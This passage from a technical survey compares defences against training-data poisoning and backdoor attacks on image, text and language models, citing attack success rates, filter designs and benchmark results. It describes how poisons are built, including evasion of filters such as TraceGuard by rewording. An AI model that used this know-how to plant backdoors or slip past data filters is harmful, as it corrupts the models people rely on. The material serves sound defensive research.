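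A single poison failed when the whole network was retrained. In a test with a poisoned frog image and a target aeroplane image, retraining changed the early layers so that the frog had frog-like features again, and the target stayed grouped with the other aeroplanes. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when it used 50 poisons, each containing a faint overlay of the target, to make the network classify a bird as a dog.

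Gradient matching, the attack that EPIC mainly defends against, instead makes each training step that fits the poisons also move the model toward misclassifying the target. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered 1% of CIFAR-10, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on networks trained from scratch, compared with 1.25% for feature collision under the same conditions. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time after altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 per pixel value. On Google's commercial training service, whose model the attacker could not inspect, the attack used larger alterations to 0.1% of the images and succeeded in only one run out of five.

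A clean-label backdoor adds a pattern that predicts the class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used faint sinusoidal stripes on traffic signs. On MNIST, they made the background slightly brighter from left to right. When they altered 20% of the images of one digit, the attack succeeded 23–77% of the time, depending on the digit. At 40%, it succeeded 69–91% of the time. Doubling the strength of the pattern at test time raised that range to 86–99%, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed above 97%.

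These shares are much larger than a dirty-label backdoor needs, even though 40% of one digit is only about 4% of MNIST. Once the network recognises a 4 by its shape, the gradient of a correctly labelled 4 is close to zero, so further training on it does little to teach the network the pattern. When the label is wrong, only the pattern predicts it, so learning the pattern reduces the loss.

An optimised pattern can work with far fewer images, such as the 25 in the earlier tests of Narcissus.

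### Deep nearest-neighbour filtering

A feature collision can itself reveal the poison. If a picture labelled "frog" has the features of an aeroplane, most of its neighbours in feature space will be aeroplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a filter:

1. Compute every training point's features with an existing network.
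2. Find each point's k nearest neighbours in feature space.
3. Remove the point if its label is not the most common label among those neighbours.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 against feature collision and against the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space. The feature-collision tests used sets of 50 poisons, and the polytope tests put five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images. All the attacks had succeeded without a defence.

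| Filter | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

None of the attacks worked after the neighbour filter. Its advantage over distance from the class centre was large only for feature collision.

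The filter needs a large k. With five poisons close together and k = 3, a poison's three nearest neighbours could all be other poisons with the same label, and the filter would keep it. Koh and colleagues' clustered poison evaded a distance-based neighbour filter in a similar way. With k = 50, at most four neighbours are poisons, and clean images of the target's class outnumber them, so the filter removes the poison. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k between one and two times the size of a class. Larger values remove too many clean images.

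This rule assumes classes of similar size. If the target's class is small, it may not have enough members to outvote the poisons' label. In tests, the defence became less reliable when the target's class was less than 70% as large as the others. Copying its examples until the classes were equal made the defence nearly perfect again.

A more serious limitation is that the features came from networks trained on clean data. The defender filtered the new data before fine-tuning the network. A defender without such a network would have to train one on the poisoned data, and Shafahi and colleagues showed that this can move a poison back among its own class. The neighbour filter would then miss the poison, because its label would match those of its neighbours.

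The filter is also designed to catch only one kind of attack. Faint stripes on a speed-limit sign don't necessarily give it the features of another sign, so its neighbours may still share its label. Peri and colleagues warn that the method may not work when poisons do not cluster near the target.

### What each score can detect

Small alterations barely affect distances between raw images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each typically differs from its class average by 60. The image is then about 3,330 from the class centre. An attacker who changes every value by 16, in directions unrelated to those differences, moves the image by about 890. The two distances combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so the poisoned image is about 3,440 from the centre, only 3.5% further than before.

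The table shows how a clean-label poison should affect each kind of score and what researchers have measured.

| Score | Should the poison stand out? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Rarely, because the alteration is small | 3.5% further from the class centre in the calculation above |
| Neighbours' labels | Yes, if its features move into another class | Peri and colleagues removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons |
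| Position in feature space | Only if its features move away from its class | Geiping and colleagues did little better than chance against gradient matching |
| High loss | Rarely, because the label fits the content | Yang and colleagues removed mostly clean data and left effective gradient-matching poisons |
| Early low loss | Only if the network learns a trigger quickly | Loss fell more slowly for wavy stripes than for most triggers; for another clean-label attack, isolation found only poison at a 10% rate and none at 5% |
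| Loss trajectory | Possibly, if the network learns the trigger at an unusual speed | Telltale found 24 of 25 Narcissus poisons; BaDLoss left wavy stripes largely effective |
| Gradient | Often, if the poison has a strong effect | Hong and colleagues measured larger gradients on overlaid images; EPIC found effective gradient-matching poisons by their isolation |

All the evidence for filtering by early loss or loss trajectories comes from backdoor attacks. Targeted attacks such as feature collision and gradient matching have no trigger for the network to learn, so these results may not carry over to them.

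Geiping and colleagues tested outlier filtering after putting 2,000 poisons into one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons. If it chose only from that class, as the totals suggest, random removal would have eliminated about 200. The filter therefore removed about a quarter more poisons than random removal would, which is slightly better than the paper's description of it as only marginally better than random guessing. It still left seven-eighths of the poisons in place.

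Correctly labelled poisons may be hard to detect partly because of when a filter checks them. Yang and colleagues found that effective gradient-matching poisons could lie inside their own class, inside the target's class or on the boundary at different points in training. A filter that checks their features only once may do so when they look normal.

A poison can look normal to a person, under one score or under every score, and each claim needs its own evidence. Whether a person notices a poison depends on how strongly the image was altered. Shafahi and colleagues found that an overlay at 30% opacity was often hard to recognise, while one at 50% was noticeable. An image can also look like a frog to a person while its features are close to those of aeroplanes.

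Gradient-matching poisons look normal under some scores, including loss and distance in feature space, but isolated gradients can reveal the effective ones. These experiments don't show that a poison could pass every filter, because none of them optimised a poison against all the scores together and checked that the attack still worked.

### Can a filter tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* uses an example about hats to support its claim that detection requires assumptions. The researchers pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these photographs became more likely to label other pictures as cats when they contained a hat.

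Someone could have collected an identical dataset without malicious intent because many of the cats wore hats. A filter that receives only the data must treat the two datasets the same way, so it will either remove legitimate cats in hats from one or miss the backdoor in the other.

Some triggers work without any attack on the training data. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet often label a picture "tennis ball" if someone adds a tennis ball to it. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

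The argument rules out a filter that correctly identifies malicious examples in every possible dataset without assuming anything about the clean data or the attack. It does not rule out a filter that works against attacks that meet some condition, or one that uses information from outside the dataset. For example, a clean reference set might show that cats rarely wear hats, and records of where the pictures came from might show that one contributor supplied all the pictures with hats.

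A defender may not need to know the intent either. A model that labels anything in a hat as a cat is faulty whether or not anyone intended it. Removing some of those photographs might correct the fault, but the model may then do worse on real cats in hats.

Nobody altered the training data in the tennis ball example, so there was no poison for a filter to find. The hats are a better example of a natural-looking poison, but the researchers did not test whether existing filters would detect them. Their filtering experiments used other triggers on CIFAR-10.

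In those experiments, they assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature when k such examples are in the training set. If a backdoor does not work without poison but works well with p poisons, g must rise somewhere between 0 and p. To estimate these changes, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset for nearly every test. They then usually removed the 10% of examples most closely associated with strong features.

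The table shows accuracy on test images containing the trigger, so a high figure means that the backdoor no longer works.

| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 5% poison | 11% | 11% | 13% | 84% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% poison | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label, 5% poison | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |

A correct label does not always make poison harder to find. Spectral signatures stopped both clean-label attacks but failed against the dirty-label one. The strongest-feature filter worked against all three attacks, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two or three percentage points.

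Its assumption can fail when there is too much poison. In another dirty-label test, with 5% poison, random halves of the dataset already contained enough for the backdoor to work fully. Adding one more poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger's estimated strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% subsets instead, but a defender who did not know about the attack would have no obvious reason to choose that size.

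### TraceGuard and the cost of hiding

A poison may be able to hide any one oddity, but a small group of poisons must still influence the model strongly enough for the attack to work. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this shared influence in datasets that pair images with text. Each poisoned caption may suit its image, but the poisons may repeat a phrase or link the same two concepts.

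Their filter uses existing image and text networks, so the defender does not have to train a model on the suspect data. It computes six measurements for each pair:

- how similar its text is to the texts of similar images;
- how similar its image is to the images of similar texts;
- whether going from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same examples as going the other way;
- how much similarity to its neighbours drops between images and text;
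- how common its most frequent phrase is in the dataset;
- how much closer its text would be to the texts of similar images if one phrase were missing.

TraceGuard combines these measurements into five rankings. An example's agreement score is the number of rankings, from 0 to 5, in which it falls in the top 10%. An unusual clean example may rank highly for one reason, but the filter relies on poison ranking highly for several.

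It then takes one ranking and decides how much of the top to treat as suspicious. For a share p of the dataset, let c be the average agreement score inside that share minus the average outside it. The filter requires c to be at least 1 and chooses the p that maximises

p(c − 2).

Suppose c is 4.2 for the top 5%, 3.5 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%. The results are 0.11, 0.15 and 0.04, so the filter selects the top 10%. Finally, it may replace this selection with a better-separated group, such as all examples containing a phrase that is common among the suspects but rare elsewhere.

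Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against 19 attacks, including nine on data for fine-tuning models that take images and produce text. Its average detection rate was 98.4%, with 5.4% false positives. The next-best detection rate was 46.9%, with 23.0% false positives, from VDC, a filter that checks whether images and text are consistent. Against Shadowcast, whose poisoned pairs look plausible, TraceGuard found all the poison, while VDC found 14%.

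After filtering and retraining, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases. One of those 13 attacks had a success rate of only 0.02% before filtering, so it can't be used to judge the defence.

A high detection rate did not always stop the attack, because the few poisons that escaped could be enough to sustain it. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate after retraining was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without a defence. In a separate test, removing only the detected poisons left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

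To test whether hiding poison makes an attack less effective, the researchers weakened five attacks without changing the amount of poison. As the attacks became less effective, the poison's measurements moved closer to those of clean data. Hong and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in gradients, which differed more from those of clean images when the poison was stronger.

Attacks designed to evade TraceGuard had mixed results. For the BadCLIP++ attack, changing both the images and the wording reduced the detection rate to 1%, but also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. For a text-guided backdoor, using two alternative phrasings lowered the detection rate to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. An attacker can therefore hide at least some poison and keep the attack partly effective.

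TraceGuard also missed rare poison, failing to detect BadCLIP++ at all four rates tested below 5%. It removed 5–10% of the examples in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a clean dataset that mixed sources, so natural groups of examples can produce the same agreement between rankings.

### Fluent poison in fine-tuning text

Poisoned text can be fluent but false. For instance, an attacker might change one date in a news summary, and a reader would miss the mistake without comparing the summary with the article. Such a poison looks normal but is not clean-label under the definition used here.

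The earlier tests of perplexity and loss on language-model data suggest that filtering out awkward or high-loss text is a poor way to catch correctly labelled poisons.

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tried to find fluent poison by its effect on the model. They altered summaries in fine-tuning sets to reverse the sentiment, add toxic content, change a fact or introduce bias against a demographic group. For the last two, a language model made one small edit to each summary and kept its length and style.

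The filter first fine-tunes a model on all the data. It then estimates each example's influence, which is how much giving that example more weight in training would change the loss on 1,000 clean documents. It runs separate checks on the most influential 20% for reversed sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and bias, and flags any example that fails at least one.

When 10% of the data was poisoned, the most influential fifth of the data contained 71% to 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. Influence is therefore a useful signal even when the text reads well. The checks that follow match the four attacks in the test, so an influential poison with a different purpose could pass all of them.

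The reported detection rates after these checks, 84% to 94%, are hard to reconcile with the first stage's results. For sentiment attacks on one model, the final detection rate was 93%, but the candidates contained only 86% of the poison, and a filter can't find poison outside its candidate set. If the final figures count only the poison among the candidates, the overall detection rate would be about 80% in that case and about 60% in the worst case.

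The same question applies to the adaptive test, in which the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence. Thota and Nilizadeh report that detection fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. But if only the high-influence third of the poison reached the checks, and 73.8% is the detection rate at that stage, then the filter found about a quarter of all the poison.

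## How the filters compare when tested side by side

Most results so far come from the filters' own designers, who also chose the attacks and datasets. Two large benchmarks have since tested many backdoor defences under shared conditions, and the older filters did badly in both. Smaller comparisons cover poison without a trigger and newer kinds of model. The rankings often change with the test set-up, sometimes completely.

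### BackdoorBench

In the January 2024 version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences against 12 attacks, using four image datasets, four network architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They report 11,492 results, about three-quarters of all possible combinations. Many of the defences repair a network after training, for example by removing suspicious neurons or fine-tuning on clean images, rather than filtering the training data.

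The benchmark scores each defence by

(max(0, A) − max(0, C) + 1) / 2,

where A is the fall in attack success rate and C is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. The score can be generous. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 40% with no loss of accuracy gets 0.8, although the backdoor still works four times in ten.

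Most defences scored well against BadNets, but scores against the Blend attack were low on every dataset. Wu and colleagues found activation clustering and spectral signatures ineffective on all four datasets and advise against using them.

A ranking of defences made at one poisoning rate may be wrong at another, because the rate affects defences differently. With activation clustering, spectral signatures and several training-time defences, attack success usually rose with the poisoning rate, because more poison got through. With fine-tuning, attack success rose and then fell as the rate increased. The network fitted the clean fine-tuning images less well at 10% poison than at 5%, so fine-tuning changed it more. Anti-Backdoor Learning also benefits from more poison, which helped it isolate the right images in the clean-label test.

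### Meta-Sift on two datasets

In the newest large comparison, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025) tested 15 defences against five backdoor attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Every defence ran at its default settings, on both poisoned and unpoisoned data. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

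The Meta-Sift defence looks for a clean subset of the data rather than for the poison. The table compares it with spectral signatures. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures, CIFAR-100 | Meta-Sift, CIFAR-100 | Spectral signatures, ImageNet | Meta-Sift, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% / 69.1% | 0.4% / 12.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 70.9% |
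| 0.5% | 41.4% / 53.6% | 8.3% / 12.6% | 83.5% / 14.0% | 0.1% / 71.0% |
| 1% | 63.5% / 57.9% | 22.7% / 12.3% | 84.6% / 16.0% | 0.2% / 70.8% |
| 5% | 79.6% / 55.0% | 47.5% / 12.2% | 97.7% / 15.5% | 0.5% / 71.1% |
| 20% | 95.3% / 46.5% | 68.3% / 9.1% | – | 1.4% / 70.8% |

On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift reduced the classifier's accuracy far below the roughly 80% average of networks trained on clean data without a defence. On ImageNet, it was the only defence that both kept accuracy high and stopped the attacks. The ImageNet result varied surprisingly little across poisoning rates. Networks that started from weights trained on clean ImageNet and barely changed would produce the same pattern, so the test is worth repeating with networks trained from scratch.

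The results for spectral signatures may partly reflect how the benchmark measures poison, which is as a share of the whole training set. A rate of 0.5% on ImageNet means about 6,400 poisoned images, while a class has only about 1,300 clean ones. If all the poison carries one label, it outnumbers the clean images in that class by five to one. The clean images then lie further from the class average, and the filter gives them the higher scores. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 1% is enough to put as many poisoned images as clean ones in the class. The amount of poison can't explain the filter's effect on unpoisoned data, where it lowered accuracy by about 11 points on CIFAR-100 and left the ImageNet networks no better than chance.

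Anti-Backdoor Learning did no harm on clean CIFAR-100, but its accuracy fell to 53.1% at 5% poison and 17.9% at 20%. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 69.7% without poison and at most 0.2% with any amount of it.

Small differences in such tables may be noise. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

The choice of attacks also affects the comparison. Hou and colleagues recorded the first ten epochs of training under a patch attack and a warping attack. When all the poison had one target label, attack success soon approached 100%. In all-to-all and untargeted attacks, attack success stayed below clean accuracy. A benchmark that uses only attacks with one target label will therefore favour filters that look for quickly learned examples.

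### Attacks that were weak to begin with

A filter can also look effective because the attack would have failed anyway. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated the original tests of four attacks that their designers had described as clean-label. They then ran the same attacks under standard conditions, with randomly chosen targets, ordinary training and no pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

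| Attack | Original set-up | Last layer retrained, network known to attacker | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the original experiments gave the attacker very favourable conditions. One put no fixed limit on pixel changes, and a poisoned picture of a cat became unrecognisable. Ordinary training with randomly cropped and flipped images reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored the target image.

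Some attacks still worked. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network, and gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time against networks trained from scratch. A useful test of a filter needs to include attacks like these and report how often they succeed without the filter. Abad and colleagues left out some results on MNIST and ImageNet because the attacks did not work in those cases.

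Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the dataset's size while keeping 1% of it poisoned. Attack success changed a lot, with no consistent trend, so equal poisoning rates do not make tests on different datasets comparable.

### Poison aimed at a subgroup

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* tests filters on mislabelled examples that lower the model's accuracy on one small group. TRIM and SEVER both received the exact number of poisoned examples, so the results show them at their best. The table shows the accuracy lost on the attacked group, in percentage points, averaged over four groups of face photographs.

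| Poisons per clean example in the group | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

The filter that performs better changes twice across three rows. Results also differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. With two poisons per clean example, TRIM removed all the damage in the worst-hit group but increased it from 24 to 26 points in another. Four groups are too few to tell which of the two filters is better.

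The backdoor filters did little better. On the face photographs, activation clustering found all the poison, but it also discarded so much clean data that the group's loss fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training set but found only 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than random removal would have found.

### Comparison with random removal

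Few tests compare filters with random removal, although this comparison shows how much of a filter's success comes just from discarding data. Much of BaDLoss's lead on CIFAR-10, for example, came from removing more images than the other filters did.

In the TraceGuard tests of September 2026, Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with removing the same amount of data at random. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, random removal left attack success above 87%, while TraceGuard reduced it to 4.2%. They also compared TraceGuard, which chooses how much data to remove, with a version that always removed 5%. Across five attacks, attack success was at least 59% with the fixed version and at most 3.2% with the adaptive one. When 20% of the data was poisoned, removing 5% could have eliminated at most a quarter of the poison.

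Comparing the older filters with random removal also changes their ranking in the same tests. Li and colleagues treat VDC as the strongest because it had the highest average detection rate. But it also removed nearly a quarter of the clean data, so its detection rate was only about twice its rate of removing clean examples. CLIPScore, which removes pairs whose text matches the image poorly, caught 36.5% of the poison and removed 4.6% of the clean data, a ratio of about eight to one. CLIPScore is better for a defender who can't lose a quarter of the data, though it found none of the poison in two of the 19 attacks.

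### What the defender knows in advance

Extra information can easily decide how defences rank. In BackdoorBench, the fine-tuning defences receive a set of clean images equal in size to 5% of the training set. Spectral signatures and Anti-Backdoor Learning do not use this set.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) compares defences for models that predict a number. TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones, probably because enough poison shifts the model so far that clean points look like outliers. DUTI, which uses a trusted dataset, did well overall but poorly on Boston house prices. The paper's own method, BayesClean, beat most of the others once poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data.

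Settings can matter as much as data. For example, Anti-Backdoor Learning did much better on CIFAR-10 when researchers tuned it than with its published settings. Using default settings avoids giving a tuned defence an unfair advantage, but Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look less effective than they could be.

Many papers also leave out information that a defender would need. Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, about 5% report running time and 58% consider an adaptive attacker. Most do not discuss what happens when there is no attack, which can hide a serious fault. ASSET, for example, discarded over a third of CIFAR-10 when none of it was poisoned.

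### Detection rate or attack success

*GradSentry* compares three filters on a language model with 7 billion parameters, with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. CUBE clusters the features of a small network trained on the suspect data, while GraCeFul and GradSentry use gradients. These are the results on the WebQA dataset, rounded across the attacks:

| Filter | Detection rate | Clean share of removed examples | Attack success after filtering | Filtering time |
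|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | about 65% | 0% | about 260 s |
| GraCeFul | about 89% | about 0% | 0% | about 200 s |
| GradSentry | 100% | about 44% | 0% | about 105 s |

All three filters stop the attack. GradSentry is the fastest and catches all the poison, while GraCeFul discards the least clean data. Detection rate alone doesn't show whether the poison that gets through is enough for an attack to work. GraCeFul missed 11% of the poison, which was too little to create a backdoor, but in the TraceGuard tests, the 9% that got through was enough to keep the ToxicTextCLIP attack at full strength.

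### Newer tests on text, software and image-text models

There are still few shared tests of filters for models that take images and produce text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) benchmarks attacks on such models and leaves defences to later work. The broadest comparison of filters is the TraceGuard study, which tests its own method against others.

Much of the other recent evidence comes from papers that propose attacks, whose authors have the opposite incentive because a new attack looks stronger when existing filters miss it. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Beatrix, a filter that looks for unusual relationships among features, found 3.57% of the poison from a new attack, and spectral signatures also did poorly.

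*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) attacks programs that learn to recognise malware. The poisons are working software files whose features resemble those of normal training data. Spectral signatures, the sphere and slab, Beatrix, SCAn and a loss filter each removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and none reliably stopped the attack.

Filters for language-model data did no better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example, in several configurations, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary examples of mathematics instruction. Most configurations found no poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested a perplexity filter, with a false positive rate of up to 5%, on poison hidden in data that improves benchmark scores. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one task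 and none of the poison whose trigger was a topic or meaning, both less than random removal would have caught.

### The main filters

The table leaves out detection rates because most of them come from different attacks, datasets and poisoning rates.

| Filter | What it needs | What it catches | Where it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere and slab | Class centres, preferably from clean data | Distant poison when classes are well separated | Data with many irrelevant dimensions; poison inside the permitted region | Very little computing |
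| Distance to neighbours | A choice of k; works best with trusted data | Isolated points | Tight groups of poison | Many distance calculations |
| SEVER | A guess at the poisoning rate or gradient variance | Poison that pulls a linear model in one direction | Strong natural variation; rare clean groups; many attacks on deep networks | Retraining after each round |
| TRIM and trimmed loss | The share of data to keep | Points the model fits badly | Poison the model has already learned | Repeated training; loss of difficult clean examples |
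| Activation clustering | A way to decide which cluster is poisoned | Some backdoors with one target class | All-to-all attacks; deliberately mixed features | One extra training run |
| Spectral signatures | An estimate of the number of poisons | Strong triggers that form a clear minority of a class | Rare poison; poison that outnumbers its class | One extra training run; clean data from every class |
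| SPECTRE | An estimate of the number of poisons | Small groups that spectral signatures miss | Deliberately mixed features; several target classes | One extra training run and a robust covariance estimate |
| SCAn | A clean reference set | Triggers that work on one source class | Attacks on many classes; deliberately mixed features | One extra training run |
| FLARE | A stability threshold | All-to-all and untargeted backdoors | Low poisoning rates largely untested | One extra training run; features from every layer |
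| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Control of training | Triggers the network learns quickly | Slow triggers; rare poison; large datasets at default settings | Longer training; some clean accuracy |
| BaDLoss | 250 clean examples | Several different backdoors at once | Faint stripes on correctly labelled images | 40% of the training data |
| Telltale | Repeated loss measurements after convergence | Backdoors in images, sound, text and regression | Attacks that imitate clean losses untested | Very long training before filtering |
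| Deep nearest neighbours | A network trained on clean data | Feature collisions | Poison whose features stay in its own class | One pass through the network |
| EPIC | Control of training | Effective gradient-matching poison | Rare clean groups; small fine-tuning sets | Some clean accuracy; about 40% more training time in the main test |
| SEEP | A language model to fine-tune | Backdoors in text classification | Rates below 1% untested; synonym triggers partly survive | Fine-tuning twice |
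| GradSentry | Access to a language model's gradients | Poison that adds a fixed sentence to answers | Short, varied responses untested | One gradient per example; many false alarms when poison is rare |
| TraceGuard | Pretrained image and text networks | Many kinds of image-text poison | Rare poison; some reworded attacks | 5% to 20% of the examples in clean datasets |
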